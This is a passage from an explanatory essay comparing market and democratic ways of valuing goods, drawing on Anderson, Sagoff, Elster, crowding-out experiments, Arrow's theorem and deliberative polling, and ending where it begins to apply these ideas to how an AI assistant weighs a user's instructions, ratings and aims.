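| Ana saves water | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana uses it freely | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ana decides as a separate individual, she should use the water freely whatever Ben does, because she gets 4 instead of 3 if he saves water and 2 instead of 1 if he doesn't. Ben can reason the same way, so both end up with 2, although each would have had 3 if both had saved water. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

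If Ana and Ben ask what they should do as a pair, they compare what happens when both follow the same policy. Each gets 3 if both save water and 2 if both use it freely, so they should save water. Ana then has a reason to save water because that is her share of what they have reason to do together. She has this reason even if she isn't fond of Ben and doesn't care about his tomatoes.

Her own ranking of outcomes doesn't include this reason. She ranks highest the outcome in which Ben saves water and she doesn't. We could change the numbers to give her an extra 2 units for doing her share, and she would then save water even when deciding on her own. But she would have acquired that preference because she had already accepted the reason, which no one could have found by starting from her original ranking.

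Anderson argues that the principle it is rational to act on depends on who the agent takes herself to be. Ana can decide as an individual, as one of two people who share a well, or as a citizen of the town. So it matters a great deal who belongs to the "we". The residents who wanted to keep the minority family out could also have met, asked what "we" should do, and agreed unanimously by leaving the family out of the conversation. On Anderson's account of political goods, that decision would not be democratic, because they had excluded four people it directly affected.

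Ana also needs some assurance that Ben sees himself as part of the pair. If he runs his hose all night, she may have no reason to let her own beans die. A shared rule helps because each of them knows what the other has agreed to do, and accepting it together in discussion gives them some grounds for trust.

The resident who spoke about the park at the council meeting was proposing what the town should provide for its members. Ben could accept that proposal and still prefer, for himself, a parking space closer to the shops.

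## Do people value things differently as buyers and as citizens?

Sagoff's students would have enjoyed a ski resort in Mineral King, but they thought the government was wrong to approve it. A show of hands in one class is weak evidence about people in general. Economists and psychologists have studied the question with surveys and experiments, often by putting a price on something people might otherwise do or refuse to do on principle. If Sagoff and Anderson are right, the price can change whether people respond as buyers or as citizens.

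A simpler explanation is that each person has one set of preferences, and the price changes her situation. It may affect what she pays, what she knows or how responsible she feels. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a preference that takes everything into account can include a wish to do one's duty. Still, the details of a study sometimes fit one explanation much better than the other.

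### Paying residents to accept nuclear waste

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors makes them less willing to give. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, recall that the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow discussed his claim but assumed that the effect of a payment simply adds to the effect of altruism.

Suppose Ana values helping others by giving blood at 5 units, the discomfort at −4, and a payment at 2.

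Unpaid: 5 − 4 = 1

Paid, if the motives add up: 5 + 2 − 4 = 3

Paid, if payment cuts the value of helping to 1: 1 + 2 − 4 = −1

In the last case Ana stops giving, perhaps because she now feels like a supplier. Economists call this crowding out. A payment worth 5 would lead her to give again, since 1 + 5 − 4 = 2. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that early research on students found a similar pattern. Moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered, and larger ones raised it again.

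Frey and Oberholzer-Gee looked for crowding out in Switzerland, which needed somewhere to bury nuclear waste. They asked 305 residents of one possible site whether they would accept the waste in their community, and 50.8 per cent said yes. When the same people were asked to suppose that parliament had decided to pay every resident thousands of dollars a year, only 24.6 per cent said yes. In a second survey of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). The researchers also raised the offer to those who had refused the money, in some cases to $8,700, and almost nobody changed their mind.

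These answers don't fit the assumption that motives add up. One set of preferences could still explain them if residents took the money as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. But when the researchers asked, few respondents saw a link between the size of the payment and the size of the risk. Residents might also have refused in the hope of a better offer, though that is less likely because the better offers had little effect.

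Satz (2019), in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?*, suggests that the residents may have felt bribed. Without an offer of money, they could ask whether their community should do its part for the country, but once money was offered, saying yes might look like selling their consent. This is the result that best fits Anderson's idea of two ways of valuing. However, both the money and the waste were hypothetical, and people who answer the same question twice in one interview may not want to look as if they can be bought.

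### Fining late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied parents' behaviour at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and if a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. These six dropped the fine after week 16, and the other four never had one.

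Averaging the figures for each centre gives the number of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

So lateness roughly doubled when it began to cost money, and it stayed high when it was free again.

The first of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations relies on social norms. Before the fine, parents may have thought of the teacher as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. Once there was a fine, they may have thought of her extra time as something they could buy whenever they liked. This explanation is close to Anderson's contrast, but it doesn't explain why parents kept coming late after the fine ended, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to account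 for that.

Their second explanation is that parents learned from the fine that the manager was lenient, which doesn't require any change in how they value the teacher's time. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who came late. Suppose Ben would pay 15 shekels for an extra half-hour at work. He thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the manager will expel his child if he is late, and he would pay 2,000 shekels to avoid that. Before the fine, being late has an expected cost of 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 shekels, which is more than the half-hour is worth to him, so he leaves work on time. When the manager announces a fine of 10 shekels, he infers that nothing worse will happen. Being late now costs him only 10 shekels, so he stays at work. After she removes the fine, he still knows that she is lenient, so he keeps coming late.

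The information story therefore explains the last four weeks more easily, but Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data can't rule out either explanation. They mention another experiment that favours the rival explanation. They paid people a flat fee to answer 50 IQ-test questions and offered some of them a bonus for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel did worse than those offered no bonus. People can't learn from a tiny bonus whether they will be punished, though they might infer that the task doesn't matter much.

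*Revenge of the Game Theorist*, on Bet On It, recounts that the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the day-care result and complained that behavioural economists accept attractive findings too easily. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini 2005) reports a new study with some changes he had suggested. The follow-up again covered ten centres, this time for 18 weeks, and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose in the six centres with a fine and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before. If the fine had mainly destroyed people's consideration for the teachers, we might expect the biggest change among punctual families, who presumably had the most consideration to lose. The larger increase among the often-late families slightly favours the simpler explanation, but those families may also have had the most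 to gain from staying at work.

Fines don't always have this effect. In later online experiments, people who imagined being one of the parents said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would go back to their old habits when it ended. People may react differently to a real fine, but lateness also fell in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine after it began fining late parents at its 32 leisure centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin found about 159 late pick-ups a month in 2012 and 96 a month in 2013.

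The Asnières council consulted parents through a working group before introducing the fine, rather than just putting up a notice, and explained the fine by describing how lateness affected staff. The mayor told councillors about a parent who had been seen shopping before turning up an hour late without an apology. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in the worst cases. Deschamps and Pénin credit all these features. Consultation and explanation would matter on Anderson's account, because parents who have discussed a rule with one another have grounds to see the fine as a penalty for breaking it. But the threat of exclusion would also have kept Ben punctual in the example above. The town introduced everything at once and had no comparison group, so its figures can't separate these effects.

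Crowding out by money therefore seems possible but far from universal. Gneezy and his co-authors reach a similar view in a review chapter, *Incentive based interventions*, citing some studies in which incentives did nothing and others in which they backfired. Satz also thinks that crowding out isn't inevitable and that governments can sometimes use prices for good ends.

### Trading the lives of mice

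*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) tested more directly whether people behave worse in a market. Participants in Bonn chose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from laboratory research and due to be killed, but the researchers kept alive those that participants saved. Some people decided alone whether to take 10 euros and let a mouse be gassed. Others bargained in pairs, as "buyer" and "seller", over how to divide 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. In a third version, several buyers and sellers traded together.

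Of those who decided alone, 45.9 per cent took the 10 euros. Among sellers, 72.2 per cent in the two-person market and 75.9 per cent in the larger market accepted 10 euros or less. With morally neutral goods, it made little difference whether people decided alone or in a market. In Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013), an environmental law blogger took these results as support for Sagoff, though he warned readers that they confirmed what he already believed.

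Falk and Szech's explanation is less favourable to Sagoff than the blogger suggests. In the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), they say that traders can share their guilt and, in a large market, tell themselves that someone else will make the trade if they don't. A seller who thinks like this may value the mouse as much as she did before and simply have an excuse to trade. Breyer and Weimann go further in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014). They call the claim that markets erode moral values unfounded and think the results support the opposite conclusion.

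The experiment was also flawed because people who decided alone did so once, while those in the markets had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of markets from the effect of repetition in an experiment in Zurich. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The researchers made the donation unless participants chose to take up to 20 francs instead. In a separate group of 62 people, all but one expected most others to call taking the money inappropriate, which confirmed that this was a moral choice.

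Bartling and colleagues used four conditions, with about 100 people making decisions in each. Participants decided individually or bargained in pairs, and they did so either once or ten times. An individual's decision also affected how much a passive partner received, so in every condition refusing the money cost someone else money too. When the researchers compared individuals who decided once with pairs who bargained ten times, as Falk and Szech had done, they found the same difference. But the other conditions showed that the difference was caused by repetition rather than by the market.

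Part of the effect of repetition may be arithmetic. Falk and Szech classified each trader by the lowest price he or she accepted in any of the ten rounds. Suppose that everyone has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to temptation in any one round. Then 10 per cent will give in if they decide once, but the proportion who give in at least once in ten rounds is much larger:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Nobody's values have changed in this example. Bartling and colleagues therefore also compared people's median prices, and compared the conditions round by round.

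Competition, a feature of many markets, may still have a small effect on moral behaviour. In 2023 Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues pooled 45 experiments, designed by separate research teams, that tested for such an effect. With more than 18,000 participants, they found a small harmful effect on average, though the estimates varied a good deal with the design. The average effect was much smaller than the gap between 46 and 72 per cent in the mouse experiment. That experiment is now poor evidence for two ways of valuing, because repetition alone can explain its main result.

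### Refusing to name a price for nature

When analysts ask people what they would pay to protect a forest or a view, some refuse to answer, offer nothing or name an impossible sum because they object to the question. Economists call these protest answers. They are especially common when analysts ask how much money people would accept in return for damage. In a 1980 article on air pollution in the American Southwest, Robert Rowe and colleagues reported that when people were asked what they would accept for hazier views, about half refused to take part or wanted infinite compensation.

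Survey respondents who demand an infinite sum more likely mean that the air isn't for sale, or that the power company has no right to dirty it, than that this is their price. They seem to be treating the survey as a question about what is right. These protest answers are more direct evidence for Sagoff's distinction than anything from the day-care centres, because respondents often give their reasons.

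But respondents protest for various reasons. Someone who says the polluter should pay may be willing to put a price on the air if the polluter pays it. Others may distrust the government to spend the money properly, or think they pay enough tax already. Researchers can check for objections to the method of payment by changing it. Someone who refuses to donate but would accept a tax that everybody pays was objecting to the method, not to pricing the view.

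Analysts usually try to separate protests from genuine zeros and leave the protests out. Suppose the council asks 1,000 residents what they would pay to keep the park. Of these, 600 offer £10 each, 200 offer nothing because they don't care about it, and 200 offer nothing because they think a public park shouldn't depend on what people will pay.

If protests count as zero: 600 × £10 = £6,000

If the analyst drops them and scales up: (£6,000 / 800) × 1,000 = £7,500

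In the first calculation, the protesters look as if they don't care about the park, and in the second, the analyst treats them as if they would pay the same average amount as everyone else, so neither total reflects what they think. The analyst could defend leaving them out by saying that the survey measures willingness to pay, which these residents haven't revealed. That is reasonable as long as the council learns that a fifth of the residents rejected the question, and why.

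### Choosing a self-driving car

People can also judge differently as buyers and as citizens when no payment is offered. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six online surveys, of 1,928 people in total, about how self-driving cars should behave when a crash is unavoidable. In one survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

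In another survey, 259 people imagined riding in such a car with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy one, from 0 to 100. The average was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to minimise deaths. Participants were happy for other people to buy the second kind.

One set of preferences can explain this, even though it looks like Sagoff driving his car while voting to tax petrol. Suppose Ana cares only about her own survival and is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian. The table gives invented figures for her yearly risk of dying in a crash, in deaths per million.

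| | Other cars protect their passengers | Other cars minimise deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car protects her | 10 | 5 |
| Ana's car minimises deaths | 11 | 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over the well. As a buyer she should choose the car that protects her, but as a voter choosing one rule for all cars she should choose to minimise deaths, since her risk would then be 6 instead of 10. She wants to lower her own risk in both cases, but her answers differ because her vote helps to choose everyone's cars as well as her own.

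In *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets* (2023), Satz similarly argues that parents who choose schools separately, each looking after their own child, can leave a society more divided by race and class. No parent can prevent this alone. A parent might therefore pick a school full of children like her own and vote for mixed schools without being confused or insincere.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything in the car surveys, though. Participants disapproved of laws requiring every car to minimise deaths, which they should have welcomed if they reasoned like Ana. When 393 of them considered buying a self-driving car, the typical rating was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. They may have judged that sacrificing the passenger was morally right but that the government should not enforce it. The surveys therefore covered at least three questions: what is right, what the law should require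 and what to buy. A person's answer to one was a poor guide to their answers to the others.

### From behaviour to policy

These differences cause practical problems for anyone who measures values in one setting and uses them in another. An official who learned from the Swiss survey that half the residents would accept the waste for nothing might expect nearly all of them to accept it for several thousand dollars, and she would be badly wrong. An analyst who used people's views about which cars are moral to predict which cars they would buy would also be wrong. These are factual mistakes, and they matter even if people don't really have two ways of valuing things.

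It doesn't follow that officials should prefer what people say as citizens. Consider a landlord who despises a minority family that wants to move to his town. At a council meeting he votes to keep them out. The next day they offer him the full rent for a flat, and he accepts because he wants the money. He treats them better as a seller than as a voter. Anderson could answer that the landlord's vote wasn't a proper democratic valuation, because he had no reason for it that the family could be expected to accept. But that answer relies on a standard for good reasons, and we can't learn that standard by observing that he behaves differently in the two settings.

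Citizens' answers can also be high-minded because giving them requires little sacrifice. Someone who votes for a petrol tax knows that her vote will almost certainly not decide the result, whereas leaving her car at home means spending an hour on the bus. Her vote may express her considered view of what the town should do, or just a pleasant opinion of herself that she wouldn't sacrifice much to keep. Either could explain a difference between what people say and what they buy.

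Anderson's theory doesn't depend on finding a difference either, since it concerns how it makes sense to value things. Even if every Swiss resident had gladly taken the money, we could still ask whether they had the right to accept a risk on behalf of people who will live above the waste in 500 years. If every resident had refused it, they might have been defending a principle or just leaving the waste to a poorer village. To find out which, the government would have to ask for their reasons and judge whether they were good.

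## Does democratic valuation escape the problems of counting preferences?

After residents have given their reasons, somebody still has to decide. Suppose the council holds the kind of meeting Anderson recommends, where everyone who wants to speak about the park does so and people answer one another's arguments. They then vote, with 600 for the car park and 300 for the park. The council has counted preferences again, and it has less information than before, because the survey at least recorded how strongly people felt.

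Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, thinks most discussions have to end with a count of preferences, because people rarely have time to talk until they all agree, and they often have least time when the issue matters most. He concludes that discussion can supplement counting but can't replace it.

Anderson's defenders can reply that the two counts measure different things. In the survey, each resident reported what she wanted, while at the meeting residents discussed what the town should do. Sagoff's students gave opposite answers to those two questions, so a vote can count judgements instead of wants. But Ben can still vote for the parking space he would like, and counting votes causes problems whatever people base them on.

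### Why majorities can go round in circles

Suppose only Ana, Ben and Cleo vote, and Ben no longer likes the compromise. He now thinks paving half the park would spoil it without ending the queues for parking.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Keep the park | Pave half | Pave it all |
| Ben | Pave it all | Keep the park | Pave half |
| Cleo | Pave half | Pave it all | Keep the park |

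The chair puts the options to the vote in pairs:

1. Ana and Ben prefer keeping the park to paving half.
2. Ana and Cleo prefer paving half to paving it all.
3. Ben and Cleo prefer paving it all to keeping the park.

Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's isn't:

Keep > half > all > keep

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give great power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the chair begins with a vote between keeping the park and paving half of it, keeping the park wins but then loses to paving all of it. If she begins with a vote between paving half and paving all, paving half wins but then loses to keeping the park.

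Voters can manipulate the result too. With the first order, Ana ends up with the car park, which she likes least. If she votes for half in the first round, it wins and then beats the car park. Elster notes that voters can sometimes gain by voting falsely under every kind of rule except two. One lets a single person decide, and the other draws lots, giving each option a chance equal to its share of first choices.

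In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a rule that would turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and he asked it to meet these conditions:

- It works for any rankings the voters might have.
- The group's ranking is complete and transitive, so it never forms a cycle.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
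- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences decide the group's ranking whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of his conditions. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that we therefore can't treat the result of a vote as the will of the people, since another reasonable procedure might have given a different result.

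Arrow's theorem doesn't automatically favour the preference standard. Elster attributes such results mainly to the restriction that a rule may use only how people rank the options. A council that also knew how strong each person's preferences were could add up those strengths. Suppose Ben now gives the whole car park 1, the whole park 0.4 and the compromise 0, while Ana and Cleo keep their earlier numbers.

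Keep the park: 1 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.4

Pave half: 0.7 + 0 + 1 = 1.7

Pave it all: 0 + 1 + 0.3 = 1.3

Half wins, and there is no cycle. But this sum requires measuring the three people's preferences in a common unit, which was the hardest thing to justify in Harsanyi's argument. Without a common unit, someone who wants to satisfy preferences has only rankings and faces Arrow's problem too.

Discussion can help by adding an option, such as Cleo's idea of parking behind the church, which all three may rank first. It can also change how people see the options they have. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majorities don't cycle if voters can place the options along one line, such as from least to most paving, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies on either side of her favourite. Ben breaks this pattern by ranking the middle option last. If someone persuades him that half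 a car park would shorten the queues, he can still rank the whole car park first, but he will rank the half second, and it will then beat both alternatives.

Some evidence suggests that this happens. Christian List and three colleagues reported in 2013 that after organised discussions, participants' rankings came closer to fitting a single line, especially on issues that had received little public attention. Discussion could also have the opposite effect if, for instance, someone pointed out that the compromise would put the only remaining benches beside the exhaust fumes.

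### Giving reasons in public

Elster thinks that judging politics by the satisfaction of preferences confuses the market with the forum, the place where citizens debate. A shopper chooses between things that mostly affect herself, while a voter chooses between outcomes for the whole town. Other people can therefore object if the voter's preference is spiteful or merely reflects what he thought he could get.

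Elster describes a remedy, which he associates with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that rests on two premises. The first is that some arguments don't work in public. Ben can't persuade a meeting by saying that he wants to park near the shops. He has to say something like "people with bad knees need to park near the shops", and then somebody may ask whether he would support ten spaces for disabled drivers instead. The second premise is that people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it. Elster warns that they should come to care because they find the reasons convincing. If Ben changes his mind only because he feels awkward about saying one thing and wanting another, his new preference is no more autonomous than the fox's.

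Elster sympathises with this view but doubts that public argument removes self-interest. Many plans would benefit a town, and each gives somebody an extra advantage. People tend to believe whichever theory implies that only the plan favouring them would work. Cleo, who owns a bakery on the high street, may sincerely think that only a car park can save the street. Elster's own example is the economic theory behind the early Reagan administration.

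This objection is sound, but Cleo has still given the other residents a claim they can check. They can ask whether trade rose in towns that built car parks, which they couldn't have done if she had only said she wanted more customers.

Groups can also make people less reasonable. Elster recalls that American town meetings sometimes led to witch hunts. He points out that when many people make selfish errors separately, the errors may partly cancel out, but an error they talk one another into won't. He would trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it. A secret ballot doesn't solve the problem, because people may really change their minds when they see which way the majority is going.

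### America in One Room

In September 2019, researchers brought 526 registered US voters to Dallas for a long weekend of discussion, as Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). The polling organisation NORC had drawn the voters from a nationally representative panel. They read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. Another 844 people answered much the same questions without taking part.

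Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals. On 22 of these, the two parties' average ratings moved closer together, and the researchers counted 19 of the shifts as statistically significant. The comparison group hardly changed. Some of the movements were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
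| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn child a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Members of each party also felt warmer towards the other, by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale.

These results are strong evidence against treating political preferences as fixed. They also fit Elster's description of the forum fairly well. Democrats who turned against spending proposals talked about the national debt, and those who became less supportive of the minimum wage had heard about regional differences.

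But the experiment isn't a clean test of his two premises. Participants gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires, and the organisers avoided any vote or attempt at consensus to reduce the pressure to conform. So nobody had to defend a final position in public. The briefings, the experts and simply meeting the other side may all have contributed to the results. Agreement also doesn't prove that people reasoned well. The parties ended slightly further apart on the Green New Deal, a plan for public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, and participants may have thought about it just as carefully.

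Most of the changes also faded. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average score on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the comparison group, the long-term effect on policy views seems to have disappeared, although the participants' voting still differed a year later.

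The researchers reply that a public consultation should find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, so it doesn't matter much if they later return to their earlier views. That is a good answer for a council that discusses a question and then acts on the result, but it is less helpful to councillors who face an election ten months later, when voters may again oppose the decision.

### Who decides which reasons are good?

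Anderson's theory depends on telling good reasons from bad ones. If officials make that judgment, they can dismiss any view they dislike as unreasonable, which is the kind of paternalism Harsanyi wanted to prevent.

Her defenders can answer that the residents judge one another's reasons, and a bad reason fails because it persuades few people. Someone who relies on informed preferences is no better placed to object, since somebody must decide which of the residents' beliefs are accurate. At a meeting, the residents can at least dispute that decision.

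The charge that meetings favour people who speak well is harder to answer. Elster observes that those willing to spend much time on politics come disproportionately from the privileged. They could become a self-appointed elite, including some who take part because they want power. Suppose 60 of the town's 1,000 adults attend, and 40 of those 60 own houses overlooking the park. Bev works evenings and isn't there, although in the survey her answer counted as much as any of theirs.

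The council could choose participants by lot and give each small group a moderator, as the organisers did in Dallas. Over 90 per cent of participants there strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. These measures deal with much of the problem within the discussions, but they give power to the people who write the briefings and choose the proposals. In Dallas, an advisory committee with differing views checked the materials. Choosing by lot also leaves most citizens with no part in the discussion. Elster accepts that any institution has to trade the quality of discussion against ease of participation, and Anderson's ideal doesn't remove that choice.

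### Majorities and the freedom to leave

The minority family who wanted to rent a house can expect little from a vote. Even if the council invites them and listens to them, the town may vote 1,000 to 4 to keep them out. Anderson can deny that this is a proper democratic valuation, but the family would still be kept out. Rights enforced by a court would protect them better, and so would having another town to move to.

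Taylor argues in *Republicanism and Markets* that the ability to leave is one of the best protections people have. He starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that we are free when nobody has arbitrary power over us, meaning power to interfere in our choices at will and with impunity. Adam Smith noticed that a tradesman with a thousand customers doesn't depend entirely on any of them. The same is true of a worker with several job offers, and divorce can protect a wife in a similar way.

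Hirschman warned that the parents most able to improve a school are the first to leave it. In *Exit Left*, Taylor emphasises a less familiar part of Hirschman's argument, that people listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who can leave. For example, a wife may not need to leave her husband if he knows that she can, because he is more likely to take her complaints seriously.

The right to leave is worth little to someone who can't afford to use it. Taylor thinks no-fault divorce, which lets either spouse end a marriage without proving misconduct, may at first have hurt some dependent wives, because husbands could threaten to leave them penniless. He therefore wants the state to help people leave by funding shelters, job training, relocation vouchers and perhaps a basic income. Vasanti stayed with a violent husband because she expected to end up begging if she left. A guaranteed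 place to live would have helped her more than a right to discuss the marriage.

Exit can also put pressure on governments. When African Americans left the segregated South in large numbers during the Great Migration, some Southern authorities cracked down on lynching and improved schools to keep cheap labour. Taylor accepts, however, that laws, votes and court decisions did most to end such oppression. The evidence on helping people to move is mixed. In an American experiment in the 1990s, people in public housing who received vouchers to move to less poor districts had better mental health and less obesity five years later, but they didn't earn more. Taylor suspects their earnings didn't rise because they stayed in the same cities.

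Satz explains why giving everyone the option to leave can make people worse off. Suppose a health insurance scheme covers 80 healthy people who each cost £100 a year to treat and 20 sick people who each cost £1,600.

Premium if everyone joins: (80 × £100 + 20 × £1,600) / 100 = £400

Premium if the healthy leave: £1,600

Each healthy person saves money by leaving the insurance pool, and the sick may then be unable to afford any insurance. Satz makes the same kind of argument about mixed schools.

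The two also disagree about work. Satz points out that employers usually find new workers more easily than workers find new jobs, so she wants employees to have more say, through unions or seats on company boards. Taylor worries that unions and regulators could abuse the extra power. Satz cites research from the 1960s in five countries, in which workers whose employers consulted them felt more able to influence their government. This is only modest support for her view, because confident people may be more likely to be consulted.

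Taylor calls exit a "strong default" and admits it has limits. Young children can't responsibly choose to leave their parents, and few people can easily leave their country. Governments also have to approve the vouchers and shelters that make leaving possible. Anderson's argument doesn't require anyone to stay in a bad marriage or a hostile town. The best conclusion is that people need both a say in shared decisions and a way out when others ignore them.

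As Qizilbash explains, the economist Robert Sugden argues that markets benefit people by giving them the opportunity to choose whatever they might want and are willing to pay for, whether or not their wants are informed, rational or even consistent. This argument avoids most of the objections to the welfare claim, because Sugden doesn't say that getting what we want makes us better off. But people with less money have fewer of these opportunities. And the resident who wanted a place where people could sit without buying anything can't get it by paying for her own seat, because she wants others to be able to sit there free.

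### Trading safety against cost

Public bodies can't pay for every safety measure, and a council that refuses to weigh lives against money may make bad trade-offs between them. Suppose that, after a thoughtful discussion, such a council spends £4 million on the wall around the chemical store, which will prevent one death. A month later it refuses to spend £500,000 on a road crossing that would also prevent one. If the town has eight such junctions, the £4 million would have paid for crossings at all of them and prevented eight deaths.

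Anderson's supporters can again say that the cases differ, and that the company should pay for the wall. If the council has to pay, though, it can publish the cost per death prevented beside each proposal and ask those who favour the more expensive one to defend it. Residents would then use the figure to test their reasons rather than to settle the matter.

This is a limited concession to cost-benefit analysis. Comparing deaths with deaths doesn't require a price for a life, but the council must also choose between the crossing and longer library hours. Qizilbash argues that even if some goods are higher than others, a large enough amount of a lower good should sometimes outweigh a tiny amount of a higher one. Anderson allows some such trades, depending on what they express about the thing given up. That test works well for friendships, but it doesn't tell a council whether £500,000 is too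 much for a crossing.

### What informed preferences can save

Qizilbash thinks a welfare economics based on informed preferences survives much of Anderson's critique. Anderson accuses welfare economists of commodity fetishism, or treating the things we buy as the basic objects of our wants. Qizilbash replies by citing Kelvin Lancaster, who argued in 1966 that people want the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. We want a meal, for example, because it is nourishing or looks appetising. Economists can then link those characteristics to deeper aims such as health, friendship and understanding.

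He also denies that the standard economic case for markets justifies selling everything. Economists have proved that a competitive market reaches a Pareto-optimal result under demanding conditions, but they usually add that such a result may be unfair.

Qizilbash's defence of the theory is persuasive, but if only informed preferences count, markets fail people whenever they choose in ignorance, and he accepts that this gives governments a reason to intervene. He also says that welfare economics can't settle by itself which goods should be for sale. Anderson wants citizens to answer that question, and they still need some way to do so, so his argument leaves room for hers.

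### Which decisions suit which way of valuing?

Market valuation is easier to defend than democratic valuation when a choice mainly affects the buyer, she can easily go elsewhere, and nobody else needs to approve of her reasons. Markets also use knowledge that no meeting could collect. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that facts about what people want and can produce are scattered among millions of people and constantly change, and that prices let people act on these facts without gathering them in one place. For example, Cleo can bake fewer rye loaves on Tuesdays without having to explain her reasons to a committee.

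Franklin-Hall (2025) explains in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* that the philosopher Waheed Hussain accepted Hayek's point but thought that markets can bypass our judgement. Hussain compared them to a gym teacher who wants his pupils to run. He could order them to, or he could arrange a football match and give the winners higher grades. In the match they run just as far, and he never has to ask whether they think running is worthwhile. Similarly, each household in a town may save a few pounds by driving to a distant supermarket until the local bakery closes, though none of them judged that the town would be better without the bakery. Citizens who discuss the matter can at least ask whether they want that result.

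Democratic valuation therefore has the better case when people must live with one result, or when the decision affects their standing as equals.

| Kind of decision | Better case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bread, clothes and hobbies | Market | The buyer bears most of the consequences and can switch |
| Votes and legal rights | Democratic | Each citizen should have equal standing, whatever she can pay |
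| Parks, main roads and imposed risks | Democratic, with costs published | Everyone shares the result, and few can easily leave |
| Safety at work | Democratic, with help for those who leave | Workers can seldom bargain alone over a harness |
| Schools | Democratic for funding and admissions, with some choice | One family's choice affects other people's children |

If Ben doesn't care about an election and Charles will pay £50 for his vote, the sale would give both what they prefer. Satz objects that the vote isn't fully Ben's property, because it is part of a shared procedure in which each person has one vote. She treats national defence, legal representation and the news as similar special cases.

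Military service is harder to classify. The United States ended conscription in 1973, after Milton Friedman and others had argued that it amounted to forced labour. Satz replies that when a country pays volunteers and private contractors to fight, most citizens never have to think hard about going to war. She may be right, but conscription takes away people's freedom to leave when staying could kill them. Citizens can decide together whether a war is worth fighting and still let each person decide whether to enlist.

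Many ordinary decisions also have a democratic part and a market part. Residents can agree to keep the five parking spaces beside the health centre for patients who can't walk far, and the council can then auction permits for the rest of the street.

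## How should an AI system weigh what its user says they want?

An AI assistant usually has only one person's messages to go on and answers within seconds, whereas a town can hold a meeting before it decides what to do with a park. Developers train assistants partly on which answers people say they like, so the doubts about whether preferences are a good guide to welfare apply to these systems too.

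Suppose Ben uses an assistant to write to the council in favour of the car park. His draft claims that the high street has lost forty shops in five years, when the real number is four.

### Instructions, ratings and aims

Ben can instruct the assistant to make the letter shorter. He can rate the result with a thumbs-up. Or he can explain that he wants the councillors to take him seriously and would rather hear about a mistake now than at the meeting.

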